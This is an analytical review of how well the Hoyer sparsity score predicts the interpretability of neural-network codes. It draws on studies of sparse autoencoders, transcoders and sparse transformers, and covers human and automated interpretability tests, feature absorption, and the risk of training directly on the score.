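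These additional checks matter because the Hoyer score depends only on the pixels' values, and rearranging them doesn't change it. Five scattered pixels score the same as five neighbouring ones of the same brightness. A high score therefore shows that a concept uses few pixels, but showing that it is local requires a picture or a measure of distance.

The score can also be low for patterns with a clear structure. Tolooshams and colleagues report that their model learned wave-like filters on small images. A regular wave that fills an 8×8 image scores about 0.11, while random Gaussian noise scores about 0.23. The noise therefore counts as more localised than the wave, although a person would find the wave much easier to describe.

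A stable score therefore suggests that pixel strengths are distributed similarly across models, but the score can be stable even if the concepts are not meaningful. The paper includes no human ratings of the concepts, so the claim that they are more interpretable depends mainly on the pictures.

### Scores of network activations

Researchers can also score a network's activations without training an autoencoder, as Kuang and colleagues did for image features. These scores depend on how a layer computes its activations, even before the network is trained.

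*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* proves that squared projections exceed a given threshold far less often than ordinary ones, and presents this as a form of sparsity built into bilinear latents. For inputs of length 1 with 1,024 dimensions, squared projections exceed a threshold of 0.5 about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as ordinary ones.

But the comparison uses the same threshold, 0.5, for a latent and its square. The square exceeds 0.5 only if the latent's absolute value exceeds about 0.71, which is a stricter condition. If the threshold for the square were 0.25, the squared latent would be active twice as often as the ordinary one, because it responds to both signs.

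Squaring raises the Hoyer score. For example, squaring each value in [0, 1, 3, 5] gives [0, 1, 9, 25] and raises the score from 0.479 to 0.684, although the latents' order and the number active stay the same.

Many language models, including Qwen3, have layers that multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through an activation function. The activations of these gated layers are products too. If the sums are independent Gaussians with mean 0, long vectors of activations have these expected scores:

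| How the layer computes each activation | Hoyer score |
|---|---|
| One weighted sum | 0.20 |
| Product of two sums | 0.36 |
| Square of one sum | 0.42 |
| One sum after a ReLU | 0.44 |
| One sum after a ReLU, multiplied by another sum | 0.55 |

Replacing a ReLU layer with a gated one would therefore raise the score from 0.44 to 0.55 without any training. These scores are the same for one input across many neurons as for one neuron across many inputs, if all the entries follow the same distribution.

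For activations, the most useful baseline is often the same network with random weights, measured on the same inputs and along the same axis. A difference from that baseline reflects training, but it could still come from a few outlier coordinates that are large for every input. Scoring each neuron across inputs also helps detect such outliers, because a neuron whose activation is always large has a low lifetime score even when it raises the population score of every input.

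## Does a higher Hoyer score go with a more interpretable code?

No published study seems to have compared the Hoyer scores of latent codes with human or automated judgements of how interpretable their latents are. In the closest test, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that people understood a vision model's latents better when the latents' heatmaps had higher Hoyer scores. A heatmap shows which parts of an image activate a latent, so these scores measure sparsity across pixels rather than across the latents in a code. The evidence on codes themselves is indirect because it concerns other sparsity measures.

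### Heatmaps and human judgements

Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of six image models. For each latent they tested, they showed participants nine photographs that strongly activated it, heatmaps of those photographs, and an artificial image designed to maximize its activation. Participants then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active, or described the latent in a sentence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

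The Hoyer score of a heatmap is high when the latent responds to a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues averaged it over photographs and latents for each model, and compared the averages with three measures of interpretability:

| Measure of interpretability | Correlation with the heatmaps' Hoyer score |
|---|---|
| Participants click in the right place | 0.91 |
| Descriptions match the photographs | 0.99 |
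| Different people give similar descriptions | 0.82 |

These are strong correlations, but six models are very few. If they are ordinary correlations, the 95% confidence interval for 0.82 runs from about 0.03 to 0.98. (The paper calls them Spearman rank correlations. With six models and no ties, however, a rank correlation can be 0.89 or 0.94 but not 0.91.)

The heatmaps also affect the outcome measures. Participants see them before they answer, and another heatmap determines whether their click counts as correct. A latent with a small, clear region may simply be easier to point to. Agreement between descriptions depends least on the heatmaps and has the weakest of the three correlations.

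Because the Hoyer score ignores where the active pixels are, Colin and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps compress. Grouped pixels compress better than scattered ones. Models with more compressible heatmaps had greater agreement between descriptions, but compressibility did not correlate significantly with the other two measures.

None of this shows how many latents are active for an image, because a latent can respond to a small region whether five or 500 other latents are active.

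### How researchers test single latents

Most automated studies use a detection test or an intruder test. In a detection test, which is one kind of automated interpretability scoring, a language model uses a latent's description to predict only whether the latent is active in a text. SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a detection test. Its other tests measure whether a few latents are enough to recognise a given concept, and whether changing latents can alter one attribute of a city, such as its country, without altering the others.

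An interpretable latent can get a low detection score because its description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem with an intruder test. The judge sees four texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not (the intruder). On 56 latents from a small language model, Paulo and Belrose themselves found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Across these latents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

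Language models can therefore stand in for people reasonably well, at least for text. *C²R* (2026) also compared its judge, GPT-5-mini, with three people. The model matched 97.3% of their predictions, but the correlation between human and automated scores was only 0.74, so a judge can agree with people on nearly every prediction and still rank latents somewhat differently.

Small changes to a test can greatly change its results. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used an intruder test on latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They first checked the test on 20 latents that each responded to a known amino acid. The judge found the intruder 17% of the time when its answers were limited to 16 tokens, and 97% of the time when the limit was 512.

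Both kinds of test are biased toward sparse latents because they need examples that do not activate the latent. A latent that tracks temperature and is active on every input has no such examples. Paulo and Belrose tried a version in which all five texts activate the latent, but one does so much more or less strongly than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out at most 51% of the time, and no more often than chance when the other four activations were weak. A low score on such a test may reflect the judge's difficulty with graded quantities.

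People's confidence that they understand a latent is a poor substitute for testing whether they do. In Colin and colleagues' study, participants were most confident about latents from the DINOv2 model, which ranked last on the click task and on agreement between descriptions. This is a reason to be cautious about the selected examples that support most interpretability claims for VAEs and bilinear autoencoders.

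### Sparse models compared with dense ones

The clearest evidence that sparsity helps comes from *Sparse Transformer*, which trained small language models on children's stories. In the main sparse model, each layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight strongest active for each token. For each of 100 random neurons from each model, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and used it to classify 20 new texts, ten of which activated the neuron.

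| Model | Automated interpretability score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, with the same prediction loss as the sparse model | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, with the same number of neurons | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The model of equal width is the best comparison. All models used the same data in the same order, so the limit on active neurons is the most likely cause of the 0.2 difference.

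The paper does not report Hoyer scores, but eight active neurons out of 8,192 guarantee a score of at least 0.98. A dense ReLU layer with Gaussian inputs would score about 0.44. The trained dense model may be sparser than that but is unlikely to approach 0.98. A large difference in Hoyer score therefore probably goes with a large difference in interpretability here. The comparison has only one sparse setting, so it does not show whether eight active neurons are better than 16 or 64.

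Human ratings show the same pattern. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated SAE latents as significantly more interpretable than the language model's neurons. But SAE latents differ from neurons in more than sparsity. An SAE also has more directions, and training selects them to reconstruct the model's activations.

### Differences among sparse codes

It is harder to tell whether a sparser SAE is better than a less sparse one. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) reports a negative correlation between sparsity and interpretability, which appears to suggest that it is not. The benchmark uses pairs of stories that describe a subject in opposite ways, such as a powerful computer and a useless device. For each pair, it measures how much the most responsive latent differs between the two stories, and how far the most unusual latent departs from its average over all stories.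 The score is the sum of these two values minus 0.25 times the SAE's "sparsity".

Because of the subtraction, a higher sparsity value lowers the benchmark's score, which by itself favours a negative correlation. The paper also never defines the sparsity value, so its meaning is unclear. The widest SAEs had the lowest values, although wide SAEs usually have the largest share of inactive latents. The value therefore probably measures the number or fraction of active latents. If so, the negative correlation means that codes with fewer active latents were more interpretable.

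The comparison with SAEBench is better evidence. Over 48 SAEs, the benchmark without the sparsity term had a rank correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench's interpretability scores. Subtracting 0.25 times the sparsity value raised the correlation to 0.71. SAEBench's scores do not contain this term, so the improvement suggests a real relationship. Gulko and colleagues chose the factor of 0.25 on the same SAEs, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it would on new ones. But a factor of 1 also raised the correlation, to 0.68.

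If the value is the number of active latents, this result supports using the Hoyer score as a rough guide to interpretability when comparing SAEs of the same width. It also fits the earlier finding that two SAE designs were less interpretable with 128 active latents than with 32.

The word "sparsity" causes similar confusion in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). The paper reports a correlation between interpretability and "sparsity on the manifold", the average distance between the images that most activate a neuron. This measures how alike those images are, not how few images activate the neuron.

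Other studies find that sparse codes can still have many unclear latents. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 30,000 latents on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With 64 latents active per image, every code has a Hoyer score of at least 0.96. They measured each latent's "clarity", the visual similarity of the images that activate it most. Most of the 17,455 latents they analysed had unexpectedly low clarity.

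Clarity had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly a latent's top 20 images activated it, and a weaker positive correlation with how often the latent was active. Latents that are active more often have lower lifetime scores, so the second correlation goes against the idea that rarer latents are clearer. Part of it may come from how clarity is measured. If a latent is active on only 20 images, its top 20 include its weakest activations, while a more common latent's top 20 are all strong.

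The first correlation somewhat supports a measure that weights latents by strength, as Hoyer's does. Paulo and Belrose found something similar for text, with their own accuracy rising from 65% on average to 78% for the strongest activations. Weak activations in a code are harder to interpret, yet L0 counts them as much as strong ones. But the Hoyer score also rises when a clear concept becomes fainter, so it can discount useful information as well as noise.

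Jedryszek and Crook provide mixed evidence about how often a latent should be active. They tested Boltz-1 latents from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency, a range they chose after an earlier sampling design had given a null result. Only 17 of these 141 latents passed the intruder test, so rare activation was not nearly enough for a latent to pass.

Among the latents that passed, however, the more selective ones had better descriptions. Ten responded to their preferred amino acid only in particular contexts, such as where a protein binds zinc. Biological databases supported the described context for nine of these ten, but for only two of the six testable latents that responded more broadly to an amino acid. These groups are small, and Jedryszek and Crook identified them on the same data.

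The intruder test also mostly measured whether a latent activates mainly on one amino acid, so it could miss a latent for a structure that many different amino acids can form. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, slightly more than the language model judge's 34.3%. Of the 17 latents that passed the test, 16 also passed with this rule.

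The strongest negative result for individual neurons comes from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants studied images that activated a neuron strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The paper measured sparsity both as the share of inactive positions in a neuron's activation map and as the share of images that did not activate the neuron at all. Neither measure was strongly related to participants' accuracy.

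Colin and colleagues criticise this kind of test because participants can find the answer by elimination. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal little about the neuron. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Answering by elimination could obscure a real relationship between sparsity and interpretability, but it does not create one, and the study's neurons often had mixed meanings anyway.

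Comparisons of SAE designs add little evidence on this question. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five people rated latents from three designs, using SAEs with about 20, 75 and 150 active latents, and gave the designs similar ratings. The similar ratings are evidence about the activation function, but they don't show how interpretability changes when the number of active latents goes from 20 to 150.

### Sparse latents that miss the concepts

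*Sparse Transformer* also tests whether an SAE finds the right latents when its sparsity matches the model's. Each neuron in the sparse model adds a known vector to the layer's output. The paper trained an SAE on these outputs with 8,192 latents and eight active, the same numbers as for the neurons. It then found the SAE's closest match for each neuron's vector and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions.

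The average similarity was 0.465. Random directions would reach about 0.24, so the SAE found part of the structure but did not recover most neurons accurately. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself, reached 0.709. Both methods had the same number of latents and the same number active, so both produce codes with Hoyer scores of at least 0.98, but the transcoder's latents are much closer to the network's own neurons.

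An SAE that allows too few active latents can learn the wrong latents even if it reconstructs its inputs perfectly. Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, each with its own direction, and every input contains exactly two of them. An SAE with three latents, two of them active, can use one latent per concept, and its codes score 0.43. If only one latent may be active, the SAE can instead learn a latent for each pair (AB, AC and BC). It still reconstructs every input exactly, and its codes score 1, but no latent stands for a single concept. To find out whether A is present, someone has to check both AB and AC.

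100 concepts would form 4,950 pairs. An SAE with fewer latents than pairs could not learn them all and would have to favour common pairs. Concepts that often occur together would then tend to share a latent.

A subtler problem is feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's job. Suppose one concept is "begins with S" and another is the word "short". Their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The word "short" is always an example of both, so its activation is the sum of the two directions. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

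| Code for "short" | Active latents | L1 | Hoyer score with four latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Begins with S" = 1, "short" = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| "Begins with S" = 0, "short" = 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

In the second case, the direction of the "short" latent has changed to include the S. Both codes reconstruct the word exactly, and other words that begin with S keep their single latent. Every common sparsity penalty therefore favours the second code.

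The "begins with S" latent now has an exception that its description does not mention. A detection test might miss the exception, because most of the latent's activations still fit the description. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script has a similar gap at the prefix "al-". *C²R* proposes a training method to reduce absorption, and Paulo and Belrose list absorption among the SAE problems that newer benchmarks try to detect.

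Even a latent that passes these tests may not show that the network has learned anything. A language model with random weights still assigns each word the same initial vector every time it occurs. An SAE trained on that model could learn a latent for a common word, and a judge could describe the latent correctly. If the SAE allows eight active latents out of 8,192, its codes also have Hoyer scores of at least 0.98. The untrained network used as a baseline for Hoyer scores is therefore a useful control for interpretability scores too.

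### Two codes that break the connection

A random labelling is a more extreme case. Suppose each of a million texts is assigned a random number from 1 to 1,000 and represented by a code with a 1 at that position and zeros elsewhere. Every code has a Hoyer score of 1. Each latent is active for about 1,000 texts, so no latents are dead, all are used about equally often, and their lifetime scores are also high, at about 0.97.

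Yet the latents have no meaning. On new texts, a judge would score about 50% in a balanced detection test and 20% in an intruder test, the same as guessing. Measuring reconstruction would reveal this, because a random number contains no useful information about an unseen text. But if each training text had its own latent, a decoder could store all the texts and reproduce them perfectly. The code would then have a Hoyer score of 1 and reconstruct its training data well without explaining anything about the texts.

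The opposite case is a dense code that is easy to read. Take ten readings from a weather station, such as temperature, pressure and wind speed, and divide each by its long-run average. On an ordinary day the code might be

(1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0).

The code's Hoyer score is 0.01, close to the minimum, but anyone who knows the order of the readings can see at once that the first is 10% above average and the fifth is 20% below. No reading is zero, and setting the smaller ones to zero would make the code less informative.

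In the original units, pressure is 101,325 pascals and no other reading is above 100, so the same day's readings would have a Hoyer score above 0.99 but be no easier to understand.

Readers can understand this dense code because it has only ten latents, each with a familiar name. A code with 10,000 active latents would be hard to read even if every latent had a name. Sparsity therefore matters more when a code has too many latents to read in full.

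### When the score becomes the training target

A measure can become much less informative once models are trained to improve it. Even if codes with higher Hoyer scores tend to have clearer latents across varied models trained without the score, adding it to the objective changes how models reach high scores. Training lowers the objective in whichever way is easiest, which may not be to separate concepts.

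Combining concepts into pairs and absorbing "begins with S" into "short", as in the examples above, also raise the score without increasing the reconstruction error. The model can also weaken a faint but meaningful latent, which raises the reconstruction error but may lower the penalty by more. None of these changes makes the code easier to understand.

*Sparse Transformer* mentions an earlier example of the general problem. The SoLU activation function reduced the average activity of neurons, but its developers noted that this could hide mixed meanings instead of removing them. If a neuron responds strongly to one concept and weakly to several others, suppressing the weak responses makes it look cleaner, but later layers may still be able to use what remains of them.

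Replacing the Hoyer score with an automated judge would not fully solve this. If training rewarded success on Jedryszek and Crook's intruder test, for instance, the model could probably raise its score most easily by learning more latents for single amino acids. The average score could then rise even as latents for protein function became rarer.

Training that encourages local image features may work better. DINOv3, which was trained this way, scored 79.6 out of 100 for clicks, compared with 71 for DINOv2. Colin and colleagues find this encouraging but say it needs a direct test. The two models differ in other ways, and DINOv3 still scored below the ordinary supervised model of the same size, which reached 86.

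### Which steps of the argument hold up

The argument that sparser codes are more interpretable assumes that each input involves only a few concepts. *Sparse Transformer* supports this assumption for simple stories. According to its fitted formula, reducing the active neurons per layer from 64 to eight requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the prediction loss constant, so a few specialised neurons at a time are nearly enough to predict these stories. The assumption cannot hold for all data, because in the weather code, for example, every day has a temperature, a pressure and a wind speed.

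The paper provides a weaker test of the claim that concepts combine by addition. In the sparse model, neurons' contributions add up by design, so its results cannot show that ordinary networks work this way. In a dense layer trained to imitate the sparse one, each neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. This fits the superposition hypothesis, but the additive structure came from the sparse model.

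The claim that sparse reconstruction recovers the concepts has the most serious problems. An SAE with the correct width and sparsity matched the known neurons only moderately well. With pairs and absorption, using fewer active latents can give a simpler code with the wrong meanings. The classical theorems avoid such cases by assuming that the correct sparse solution is unique for the data.

The idea that a few clear latents make a short explanation has better support. *Sparse Transformer* looked for the smallest set of neurons that could reproduce a single prediction. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give the next word, "eat", 95% of the probability it had in the full model. Of 15 other examples, 14 reached the same level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. A person can inspect a dozen neurons, but the paper did not test whether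 readers could use these explanations to predict the model's behaviour.

There is fairly good evidence that very sparse models have clearer units than dense ones, and CE-Bench suggests that the pattern may continue among SAEs. But small differences in Hoyer score are a poor guide for ranking codes by interpretability. Colin and colleagues' SAEs all allow 38 active latents. In the five models with 7,680 latents, every code must therefore have a Hoyer score between 0.94 and 1, yet the models' scores for clicks range from 71 to 86. The sixth model, which has half as many latents and a lower minimum Hoyer score of 0.92, came second for clicks.
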